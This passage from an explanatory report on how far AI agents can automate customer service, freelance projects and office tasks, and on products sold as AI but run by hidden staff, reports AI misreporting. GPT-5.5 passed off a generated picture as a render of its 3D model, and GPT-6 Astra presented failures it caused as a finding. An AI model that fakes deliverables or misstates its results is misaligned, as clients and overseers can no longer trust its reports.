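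Later scores depend heavily on the tasks and on the software around the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on the airline tasks with one general-purpose agent program. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% at about $3.61 per task, and GPT-5 completed 30% at about $1.06. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer also has to act, as in real technical support. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of these. Today's models are newer and probably do better.

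Even a 98.7% success rate would leave about 5,200 failures a day at Taobao's volume. Real customers may also be harder to serve than simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users in such tests. Another successor, τ-trait, gives its simulated customers different personalities to make them more varied. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait's 218 tasks, which also cover telecoms and remote healthcare.

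### Paying for each resolved case

Suppliers of customer service have traditionally charged for each hour their staff work, so a supplier that automated half the work would lose half its income. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that clients increasingly pay for outcomes instead. In customer service the natural outcome to charge for is a resolved case, and the software company Intercom, for example, launched an AI agent called Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. This is close to what Bek recommends, because the client buys finished work and the seller earns nothing when the agent passes a customer to a person.

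But the contract has to define "resolved". Intercom counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or if they left without asking for more help. The second condition also covers customers who gave up.

Suppose an agent closes 700 of 1,000 conversations at $1 each, but 140 of those 700 customers come back and speak to a person. *Where will call center workers go* puts the price of a call handled by a person at $2 to $10, and this example assumes $6. The company pays $700 to the seller and $840 for the repeat conversations, or $2.20 for each of the 700 cases. If the contract excluded customers who came back within three days, the company would pay $140 less, or $2.00 per case. Either way, the agent costs at least twice the advertised price, though it is still much cheaper than a person. The calculation leaves out customers who gave up and took their business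 elsewhere.

A seller earns more under a loose definition and could raise its count by making it harder to reach a person. The buyer can protect itself by counting customers who return through any channel, including the telephone, and by paying people to read a random sample of closed conversations.

### Call-centre jobs

In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

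Timing alone is weak evidence, but Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work. In middle-income countries, employment in both grew together until the release of ChatGPT. Afterwards, call-centre employment stalled or fell, while other office employment kept growing. A general slump in office work can't explain the difference. Better websites and apps might, since they also reduce the number of people who need to call. Moving work abroad can explain a decline in one country, but not a worldwide one, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila still counts in the worldwide total.

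Employment in Philippine call centres and related services has continued to grow. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports industry association figures of 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, with 1.73 million expected in 2026. Revenue per worker also rose in 2025, as total revenue grew by 6.9% and employment by about 4%. AI may have helped Philippine workers compete for jobs. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied improved the English of staff outside the United States, and the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier.

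In July 2026 the association for the whole Philippine outsourcing industry cut its employment forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The industry employed 1.9 million people in 2025, so the lower figure would be a decline. Ammachchi also describes workers on "floating status", whom an employer can leave without work for up to six months without dismissing them, so a count of employees may include people who aren't working.

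Punongbayan points out that the old target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year, so lowering it may partly correct an optimistic forecast. American proposals to keep call centres in the United States could also discourage companies from expanding in the Philippines. Growth doesn't rule out the possibility that AI has replaced some workers, because the industry might have hired more people without AI.

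The productivity gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured could reduce staffing or leave it unchanged. If workers solve 15% more problems an hour, a company can handle the same number of requests with 13% fewer people. If the lower cost brings in 15% more requests, the company needs as many people as before. The researchers had no data on total hiring and say their study can't show the effect on employment.

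Layoff counts alone wouldn't show how many customer service jobs AI has removed. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) estimates that 30% to 45% of American call-centre workers leave each year, so a company that stopped hiring could shrink by a tenth in about four months without dismissing anyone. Researchers would need to compare hiring at similar companies with and without AI.

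## Freelance projects and office tasks

Bek advised founders to start with outsourced work because clients already trust outsiders with it and pay for a finished result. That makes the work easier to sell but doesn't show that a model can do it. Freelance projects are a good test of that. Companies buy them from strangers online, as they once bought microtasks, but each takes a professional hours or days. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of these projects acceptably in October 2025 and 41.3% by November 2026. That month, no model met the standard that one research organisation sets for its own employees' work.

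### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed. The researchers came from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data supplier Scale AI. They recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Most of the 240 projects came from these freelancers, and the researchers found or commissioned the rest elsewhere. The projects include architectural drawings, product designs, animated advertisements, sound editing, data analysis and small games.

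Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished result. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

An agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished result alone. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

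1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work, because it meets the brief less well or is much lower in quality.
2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's work.
3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better overall than the professional's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict. Mazeika and colleagues first considered giving evaluators a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

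Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, with three voting on each result. This is weak evidence that the early scores are reliable, because almost every project failed then, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. If they each accepted 41.3% at random, they would agree only 52% of the time. The same level of agreement would therefore be much better evidence for the recent scores.

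These projects suit Branwen's outsourcing test unusually well. The person who did the work also supplied the brief and the files, so a stranger should have everything needed to finish the job. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to a client, which is a large part of what many freelancers do, so the index probably overstates how much freelance work an agent could do alone. But they also left out some work that suits models, such as back-end development (the parts of a website that users don't see), because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

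The team keeps 230 of the projects private so that AI companies can't train models on them. Outsiders can inspect only the other ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI and reviews other groups' tests, rates the index "Not enough info" in its review, *Remote Labor Index*.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The scores correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240:

| Agent or model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects |
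|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

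The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Early reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, put Fable 5's success rate at 16.1%. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, 35 of which Fable 5 had completed successfully. The later figure of 15.8% implies that it succeeded on three of the remaining 22.

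With 240 projects, a score of 15.8% has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points, so the five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck. Fable 5.2 completed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1, a difference too large to easily be luck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out this gain as evidence that the new model can do work that AI previously could not, though he expects little improvement over Opus 5.5 on everyday tasks.

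The best score has doubled about every three months since the index began, but it can double only once more without passing 100%. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, also warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI will remove. A freelancer's job includes finding clients, working out what they want and revising work they don't like, none of which the index measures.

### What the agents had to work with

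Some of the increase came from better equipment. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety ran each model inside the coding program its developer provides, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. The center also added a tool that let the model look at a screen, click and type. Each model worked on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D modelling, GIMP for images and Audacity for sound. It had up to 24 hours per project and could use a powerful graphics processor.

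The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its developer charged more for the same amount of text. The first tests had a limit of $30. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, from February 2026, concluded that those tests had probably understated what the models could do.

The Center for AI Safety also gave each agent a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic, a second agent, opened the files, took screenshots and compared the result with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. Soylent had also used different workers to make and check each edit. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results, but it hasn't published the automation rate without one, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the critic and how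 much from the models.

Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 and about two and a half times as many as GPT-5.5. All three models had the same tools and critics, so those alone can't explain the difference. Fable 5's larger spending limit may have helped a little, but it mostly made up for the model's higher price.

### A floor plan and a faked picture

In one project, a client wants to redesign a bathroom. The client supplies a scan of the official property plan, photographs of the site and a set of measurements, twelve files in all, and asks for a clean floor plan with dimensions, some possible furniture layouts, and photorealistic pictures of the new bathroom.

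An architect would normally start with the plan and measurements, use them to place the walls in a 3D model, and then have software calculate a picture from the model, which is called rendering. The picture is useful because it depends on all the earlier steps. If the bath doesn't fit in the model, it won't fit in the picture either, and the client can find this out before paying a builder.

GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was a misshapen set of blocks with no surface materials. The picture therefore matched no plan, and a client who approved it might not have found out until the builder asked for the dimensions.

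Fable 5's floor plan was more accurate than those of the other two models, and its 3D model was more detailed. The Center for AI Safety still judged that a client would not accept its work, and it reached the same verdict on two other projects it published as examples. In one, the client wanted a differently shaped stone in an engagement ring. Fable 5's design looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. The other was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, where the newer models produced smoother movement that followed the voice-over more closely.

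Agents failed in more obvious ways when the index began. According to Scale Labs, 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality; some drawings, for example, looked like a child's. 35.7% were unfinished, including videos that stopped early. In 17.6% the files were damaged, empty or in the wrong format, and in 14.8% the parts didn't match, as when a house changed shape from one view to the next. The figures add up to more than 100% because some projects had several faults.

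A client can spot an empty file in seconds, but to find the faked bathroom, someone has to open the 3D model and know what it should contain. As agents stop making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may take longer to find, and clients may have to spend more on checking each project even as fewer projects fail.

### An AI judge that accepted too much

Paying experts to evaluate hundreds of projects is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see if it could do the job. The judge was an agent that opened both results in the appropriate programs, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted its strictness using four earlier models, so that it accepted about 3% of their work, as people had. They then had it judge two models it hadn't seen before:

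| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Smallest possible share of the judge's acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 (6.25%) | 43 (17.9%) | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 (8.3%) | 45 (18.8%) | 56% |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted every project that people accepted. If it rejected any of those, even more of its acceptances were wrong. A company that used this judge to choose which of GPT-5.5's projects to send to clients would have sent at least 28 unacceptable ones and at most 15 good ones.

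The Center for AI Safety says that judging a project takes the same skills as doing one. An agent that can't use 3D software well enough to model a bathroom probably can't use it to notice that someone else's model is only a pile of blocks.

The way the team adjusted the judge may also have contributed. People had accepted only 32 of the four earlier models' 960 results, and the team set the judge's strictness to match that total, but the judge could match it while accepting different projects from the ones people accepted. The critic may have added to the problem, because each new agent had revised its work until the critic, another AI agent, approved it or the money ran out. Work revised this way would tend to be accepted by an AI judge.

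The judge was better at ranking models than at scoring them. It ranked them in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer could therefore use it to choose between two versions of an agent, but not to decide whether either was good enough to sell.

OpenAI found that the automated grader for GDPval, its test of professional work, agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. An error of that size would matter much more in the Remote Labor Index, where wrongly accepting another 5% of GPT-5.5's projects would nearly double the model's score.

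### Long projects were no harder

Agents usually do worse on longer tasks, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. On the Remote Labor Index, however, a model's success rate stayed level or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to describe models by the length of task they can complete, although that measure works well for programming.

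When jobs are very different, the time each takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. An illustrator may need a day to paint a picture that a model produces in a minute. A musician can write down a short tune after hearing it a few times, and a game tester can tell within minutes that a jump is too hard, but current models can do neither reliably. Length probably still matters within one kind of work, since twenty floor plans are likely to contain more mistakes than one.

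This also makes price a poor guide to which freelance projects are easiest to automate. Mechanical Turk started with jobs worth a few cents, but the index suggests that founders would do better to choose projects by the type of work. The first agents rarely succeeded, and when they did, the work was mostly producing sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports, separating a voice from its background music, or collecting data.

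### When to try an agent first

Mazeika and colleagues also measure how much cheaper the whole set of projects would be if a buyer always used the cheapest method that worked. If an agent can do a $200 project for $50, the buyer saves $150, and if the agent fails, the buyer hires the professional and saves nothing. This measure leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which ones failed.

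A buyer who tries an agent on every project, checks the result and hires a professional when it fails pays

a + v + (1 − p)h

per project, where a is the price of the attempt, v is the cost of checking it, p is the automation rate and h is the professional's price. Suppose an attempt costs $50, the usual limit in July, and a check takes an hour at $22, roughly the average hourly rate of the professionals in the index. If the checker is always right, the costs are:

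| Automation rate | Median project | Average project |
|---|---|---|
| Professional only | $200 | $633 |
| 2.5% | $267 | $689 |
| 15.8% | $240 | $605 |
| 41.3% | $189 | $443 |

At the 2025 rate, trying the agent first loses money on both the average and the median project. At July's best rate it saves a little on the average project, and by November it saves money on the median project too. If each attempt cost $150, the limit for Fable 5, trying the agent first would not save money on the median project at any of these rates, and would save money on the average project only at the highest rate.

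These figures use the same automation rate for every kind of project. A buyer who knew that agents usually succeed at logos and fail at bathrooms could do much better by sending them only the logos. The calculation also leaves out the value of failed attempts that a professional could finish, and the days lost when the professional has to start again.

### Work that Epoch AI gives its own staff

Freelance projects come with a brief written for an outsider, while an employee's tasks often depend on what colleagues already know. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested whether an agent could do this second kind of work by having it try several of his regular tasks. It failed all of them, although Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends that people in other jobs try the same exercise.

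Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, extended the idea in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the arrangements. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

- designing graphics;
- writing short research reports;
- building interactive tools for exploring data;
- researching AI data centres;
- planning research projects.

Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. The model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI scored the work against a rubric, a list of requirements it would expect an employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model.

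Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%. They did best on well-defined work such as programming and data analysis, and worst on work that required judgement or learning from examples.

In one task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch AI's style. It produced a chart with so much information that readers would have struggled to find the point. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Branwen's argument about missing context explains only part of Fable 5.1's failure, because it had the examples. An experienced designer learns from such examples what to leave out, even though the charts don't show what their designers considered and rejected.

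In another task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other language models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person who had run such experiments before would probably have suspected the limit first.

In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

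### Why 65% of the rubric is not 65% of the job

Hong and colleagues stress that the work on all eleven tasks would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it in October. A model that met every requirement on seven tasks and none on the other four would have scored 64%, close to the actual average of 65%, but Epoch AI could have handed those seven tasks over to it. The actual models fell short on all eleven, so an employee would have had to check and correct the work on each one.

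The requirements a model meets also tend to be the easier ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into feasible experiments. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and the 35% of requirements that the model misses account for six of those hours. If the employee spends another two hours finding what is wrong, the model has saved two hours, or 20% of the work.

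Some mistakes ruin work that otherwise meets the requirements. GPT-6 Astra's experiment could have earned rubric points for tidy code, clear charts and a well-written summary even though its main conclusion was wrong. Mazeika and colleagues avoided checklists for a similar reason. Their evaluators decided whether a client would accept a project, so they could reject it for one serious fault.

The automation rate is more useful than a rubric for deciding whether to stop paying a person, but a company that plans to improve the system will still learn more from a rubric, because it shows which parts fail.

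The October results don't establish that outsourced work is easier for models than employees' work. Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of the freelance projects, and a model with that chance of success on each task would fail every task in a set of eleven about 11% of the time. Epoch AI had also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the test difficult, but it also leaves the work AI has already taken over out of the score.

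The November results are more suggestive, because Fable 5.2 had by then reached 41.3% on freelance projects and still fell short on the tasks at Epoch AI. But a model could miss the overall standard and still do a few of the tasks acceptably, and a research organisation may be harder to please than the average Upwork client. In a fairer comparison, the same evaluators would judge similar work from both sources, such as charts a company commissioned from a freelancer and charts its own designers made.

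### What buyers of freelance work did

Buyers began to change what they commissioned long before agents could finish whole projects. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023), Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared Upwork freelancers whose work ChatGPT could affect, such as writers, with those whose work it could not. After ChatGPT's release, the affected freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Freelancers with excellent records did no better than the rest, so a good reputation, which normally protects a freelancer against cheaper rivals, seems to have offered little protection against ChatGPT.

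*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) reports that clients' job advertisements for writing and programming fell by 21% compared with those for work that is harder to automate. Advertisements for creating images fell by 17% after image generators became available. The two studies measured different things, so a freelancer with regular clients may lose little work even as new advertisements disappear.

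These declines happened in 2023, when models were much weaker than the agents that completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index two years later. The most likely explanation is that clients did the work themselves with a chatbot's help. A shop owner who needs a product description knows the product, can correct mistakes immediately and doesn't need to write a brief. The index tests whether an agent can satisfy a client without help, which is much harder.

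Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, has records of what its customers spend on freelancers and AI. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Ramp economist Ryan Stevens found that the companies that had relied most on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT later cut that spending the most and adopted AI faster. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, these companies spent only about three cents more on AI.

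The figure of three cents on the dollar doesn't include the time of the employees who use the AI, so the saving is less than 97%. Suppose a company spends $6 on AI instead of buying a $200 freelance project. If an employee who costs $40 an hour needs two hours to write the prompts and correct the result, the total cost is $86 and the saving is 57%. A company may also spend less on freelancers because it no longer needs some of the work, rather than because AI replaced them.

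Bek was right that companies can easily stop buying outsourced work, since they don't have to dismiss anyone. But the start-ups he advises would have to take over the previous supplier's contract, and many of these clients seem to have ended the contract and started doing the work themselves. A founder who wants to sell product descriptions therefore competes with the client's own chatbot subscription as well as with freelancers. The founder has a better chance with work that the client can't easily check or correct, such as the bathroom plan, but has to find the faked picture before the client does.

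## Products sold as AI and run by people

A founder whose model can't yet do a job reliably can sell the finished result, have people do the work, and plan to automate it later. The customer sends a request to what looks like software, and a person answers it, much as a hidden chess master played the original Turk's games. This can be a sensible way to develop a product or a way to defraud investors, and the daily work may look the same in both cases. Facebook's assistant M, Presto's drive-through ordering, the shopping app Nate and Amazon's Just Walk Out shops all used people behind the scenes, but they differed in how much the people did and in what the companies told others.

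### Why start with people

In *Should I make a chatbot or a better FAQ?*, the statistician Jeff Leek (2016) described the plan as two steps. A company persuades or pays people to be its training set, then uses the data it collects from them to build the AI.

Suppose a start-up sells price checks on supplier invoices for $3 each and pays a bookkeeper $8 to do each one. After 1,000 invoices it has lost $5,000, which is probably less than the software would cost to build. It has found out whether companies will pay $3, which is useful if a model could eventually do the check for less. It has also seen what customers send, including contracts with handwritten changes that the founder might not have expected.

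The start-up can also use 800 of the 1,000 finished checks to write instructions for a model or to train one, and keep the other 200 as a test. Because the invoices came from paying customers, the test should have roughly the mix of easy and difficult invoices that the model would handle in practice, though the first customers may not be typical of later ones.

The plan depends on the work becoming cheaper. Software can usually handle an extra order at little cost, while a service run by people needs more staff as it grows. If the start-up never automates the checks, every new customer adds to its losses.

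### Open trials, experiments and deception

A company can tell customers that people are involved. When Facebook announced its assistant M in August 2015, it said that M was "supervised by people", according to Quartz's *Facebook is shuttering M*. Users couldn't always tell whether a person had written a particular reply, but they knew that someone might read their messages and could choose their requests accordingly.

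Researchers sometimes need people to believe that they are talking to a machine, because people speak differently to one. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, named after the man behind the curtain in the film, a hidden experimenter plays the part of the software. The subjects have agreed to be studied, and the researchers normally explain the deception afterwards. J. F. Kelley built a calendar program that accepted ordinary English this way in the early 1980s. Kelley stepped in when the program couldn't answer, added the missing words and phrases, and stepped in less as it improved. The finished program, which only had to store and look up appointments, responded correctly to between 86% and 97% of requests, depending on how strictly Kelley scored them.

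Hiding the staff from paying customers is harder to justify. Customers haven't agreed to an experiment, and they may reveal things to a machine that they wouldn't show a stranger. Investors care because a company that needs a person for every order is worth much less than one that doesn't. A founder who tells them software does the work when people do it is misleading them about the company's future costs, even if every customer is happy.

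### Facebook's M

M was an assistant inside Facebook's Messenger app that would attempt almost any request a user typed. It bought cinema tickets and ordered piñatas for employees' birthday parties, according to The Information, a technology news site. It also drew pictures on request and could try to negotiate a lower utility bill, according to Social Media Today.

The software behind Facebook's M drafted a reply to each message, and a contractor checked it. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* explains that if the draft made no sense, the contractor wrote a new one, which also signalled to the software that a better answer existed. Contractors did this around the clock for more than two years. They also carried out the tasks, and Facebook recorded how they did it. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* quotes Alex Lebrun,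 whose start-up Facebook had bought, as saying, "Everything the trainers do, we record every step."

Facebook therefore followed Leek's plan closely but badly underestimated how much data it needed. Its researchers first estimated that M could book a restaurant without help after tens of thousands of requests. A person who knew about the planning told The Information that the estimate later rose to many millions.

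M had too few users to collect five million restaurant bookings quickly. Quartz reported about 2,000 users, all in California, although Wired put the number at 10,000. If each user booked a restaurant once a week, 2,000 users would take 48 years to make five million bookings, and 10,000 would take almost ten. Facebook could have collected the data faster by admitting more users, but it would then have needed more contractors. M started with a few dozen, and David Marcus, who ran Messenger, expected to employ thousands over time, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*. The bookings would also have taught M about only one of the many things people asked for.

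Wired reported in 2018 that, by one insider's estimate, M never automated more than 30% of its work. That estimate is easy to confuse with a figure in news reports from 2017. Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot* reported that Facebook's Messenger bots in general could handle only 30% of requests without a person.

In April 2017 Facebook released a version of M across the United States that used no human staff, because it did not accept the requests that had needed them. It monitored conversations and offered a few simple actions, such as sending a sticker, making a payment or ordering a ride. Opus Research's *The New M* (2017) contrasts this with demonstrations of the older version, which suggested a last-minute gift and then bought it. Weinberg, in *How Messenger and "M" Are Shifting Gears*, describes the change as a move towards buttons, after two years in which M and other bots had struggled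 to fulfil requests without human help.

Facebook closed the version of M with human staff on 19 January 2018. It told CNNMoney that it had "learned a lot" about what people wanted from an assistant (*Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant*, 2018). It declined to tell The Register why it was closing M, how many people had worked on it or what it had cost (*Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M*, 2018). The most likely reasons for the closure are M's low level of automation and the growing estimate of the data needed. The trial was still useful because Facebook discovered the problem while M had a few thousand users instead of several hundred million.

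### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes spoken orders at fast-food drive-throughs. In a January 2025 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had made misleading statements about the product. Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of the system built on Presto's own technology used software to turn the customer's speech into text. A worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software then read a confirmation back to the customer. This version couldn't process an order without the worker. A later version could sometimes enter the order itself.

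| Version of Presto Voice | In use from | Orders that needed an off-site worker |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's technology, Hi Auto | November 2021 | Some, but Presto didn't know how many |
| Presto's first version | September 2022 | 100% |
| Presto's advanced version, at a few restaurants | June 2023 | About 70% |

Presto told investors that its system eliminated "human order taking" and completed more than 95% of orders without intervention. The 95% figure counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If a worker in Manila entered the order and nobody in the restaurant had to help, Presto recorded no intervention. The company did not explain the figure until December 2023, when the average for restaurants using Presto's own technology was 85% even by this measure.

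A restaurant manager could reasonably want that number, because it shows how often an employee has to stop making food and put on a headset, but an investor needed to know how many people Presto was paying. Some of Presto's executives saw the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that the company was advertising its accuracy while "AI is doing NONE of the work".

In November 2023 Presto said that more than 70% of orders needed one of its human agents, and that it expected the share needing none to reach "30% or better", according to Business Insider. If about 70% of orders in the pilot needed an agent, about 30% already didn't, so Presto was mostly forecasting that its other restaurants would catch up with the pilot.

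The workers may also have slowed the software's progress. Lefevre, Presto's next chief executive, told Restaurant Business in *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that the workers stepped in too often, so the AI handled too few of the unusual orders it needed to learn from. In 2024 Presto introduced a version without off-site workers. Restaurant Dive explains that this version passed an order to restaurant staff only when it detected that it couldn't finish. Without the workers in Manila, the share of orders completed without restaurant staff was the share the AI completed on its own, which is what investors had thought the figure measured.

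Presto could also have had the software prepare its own version of every order in the background while a worker entered the real one, and then compared the two. This would have revealed the software's mistakes without letting them reach customers. It wouldn't have shown how customers react when the software asks an odd question, so Presto would still have needed a trial with real conversations eventually.

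The D&O Diary reports that the SEC imposed no fine and took Presto's poor finances into account when it accepted the settlement. Nasdaq had suspended trading in the company's shares in August 2024.

### Nate and the fraud charges

Nate was an app that was supposed to let users buy anything from any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million from investors. In April 2025 the SEC sued him and federal prosecutors charged him with securities and wire fraud. He has pleaded not guilty, and the following account is the government's.

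Saniger told investors that AI filled in the sizes, addresses and payment details on each shop's website. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre did this by hand, and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Saniger restricted access to the internal page that displayed the rate and told employees it was a trade secret.

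According to the SEC's complaint (2025), an employee of a venture capital fund wrote to Saniger in February 2020 to ask about Nate's failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger answered that success ranged from 93% to 97%, looking only at "the automation piece" and ignoring problems such as declined cards. This didn't show how often people were involved, because contractors could have achieved the same success rate. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later and another $5.4 million the following year.

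The fund had tried the app, but people watching a demonstration can't tell whether hidden staff are doing the work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those people's orders quickly. In June 2021, the month Nate finished raising about $34 million more, an employee wrote to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

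That autumn Nate began using bots, simple programs that could buy only from websites they had been set up for. Saniger had told early investors in a presentation that such bots were inadequate because they crashed whenever a shop added a product or changed its design. In June 2022 a news article questioned Nate's use of AI, and the company closed the following January.

Companies accused of exaggerating their AI have usually settled, so the criminal case against Saniger may be the first of its kind to go to trial. *The First Real Test* (2026), a June client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond. Pretrial motions were due in September 2026, and the court had set a conference for 5 November.

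### Just Walk Out

In Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, customers take what they want and leave, and the system calculates their bill using cameras and shelf sensors. In April 2024 Amazon said it would remove the system from its Fresh supermarkets in the United States. The Information had reported that in 2022 about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review, compared with Amazon's target of 50, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Many newspapers retold this as a story about people in India watching shoppers through cameras.

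Amazon disputed the figure and the story. Dilip Kumar, the vice-president responsible, wrote that month that software produced the receipts and that nobody watched live video to produce them. Amazon said the people in India mainly labelled recordings to train the system, and checked a small minority of visits when the software couldn't reliably identify what a customer had taken.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone who studies a recording after a customer has left isn't watching live but may still be deciding what the customer pays. However, 70% isn't a small minority, and Amazon didn't publish its own figure, so outsiders can't tell who was right. The dispute arose because labelling a recording to improve next year's software can look like the same job as correcting today's bill, although only correcting the bill is part of the cost of a sale.

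### What prevented automation, and what has changed

M failed mainly because it accepted any request. Nate had a narrower task but had to work on an unlimited number of websites. Prosecutors say Saniger bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so even Nate, the case with fraud charges, seems to have tried to automate its work. Presto had the smallest range of requests, since a menu has perhaps a hundred items, but a customer who gets the wrong order notices within minutes. Its first version also wasn't designed to enter orders without a person.

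Language models have removed much of M's problem, which was that Facebook's software learned each kind of request more or less separately and needed examples of each. A current model can start from written instructions, so a company needs hundreds of examples to test it instead of millions to train it. Social Media Today wrote in 2018 that drawing pictures on request would clearly be hard to offer to many people, but image generators now do it in seconds. The latest scores on the Remote Labor Index also show how much software has improved since M, which had trouble booking a table.

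Nate's problem has also become smaller. An agent that can read an unfamiliar web page doesn't have to be set up separately for every shop, and a new product on the page needn't stop it. But it can still choose the wrong size, and the customer has paid before anyone notices, so the tests of repeated attempts described earlier matter more here than a successful demonstration.

Progress at drive-throughs has been slower. By August 2025, Taco Bell had installed voice ordering at more than 500 of them. Its digital chief told The Wall Street Journal that the company was reconsidering where to use the system, and that people might do better at busy restaurants with long queues. Customers had posted videos of its mistakes, and one had ordered 18,000 cups of water to reach a person. Newer models would probably refuse that order, and a simple limit on quantities would certainly block it. But a better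 model wouldn't reduce the noise in the car park, and the most capable models take extra time to reason, which is impractical when cars are queuing.

Klarna's assistant came closer to what M's designers hoped for, handling more than twice M's estimated share of chats. But its task was much easier, because people ask a payments company for a narrower range of things than they asked of M.

### What a buyer or investor should measure

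The most useful figure is

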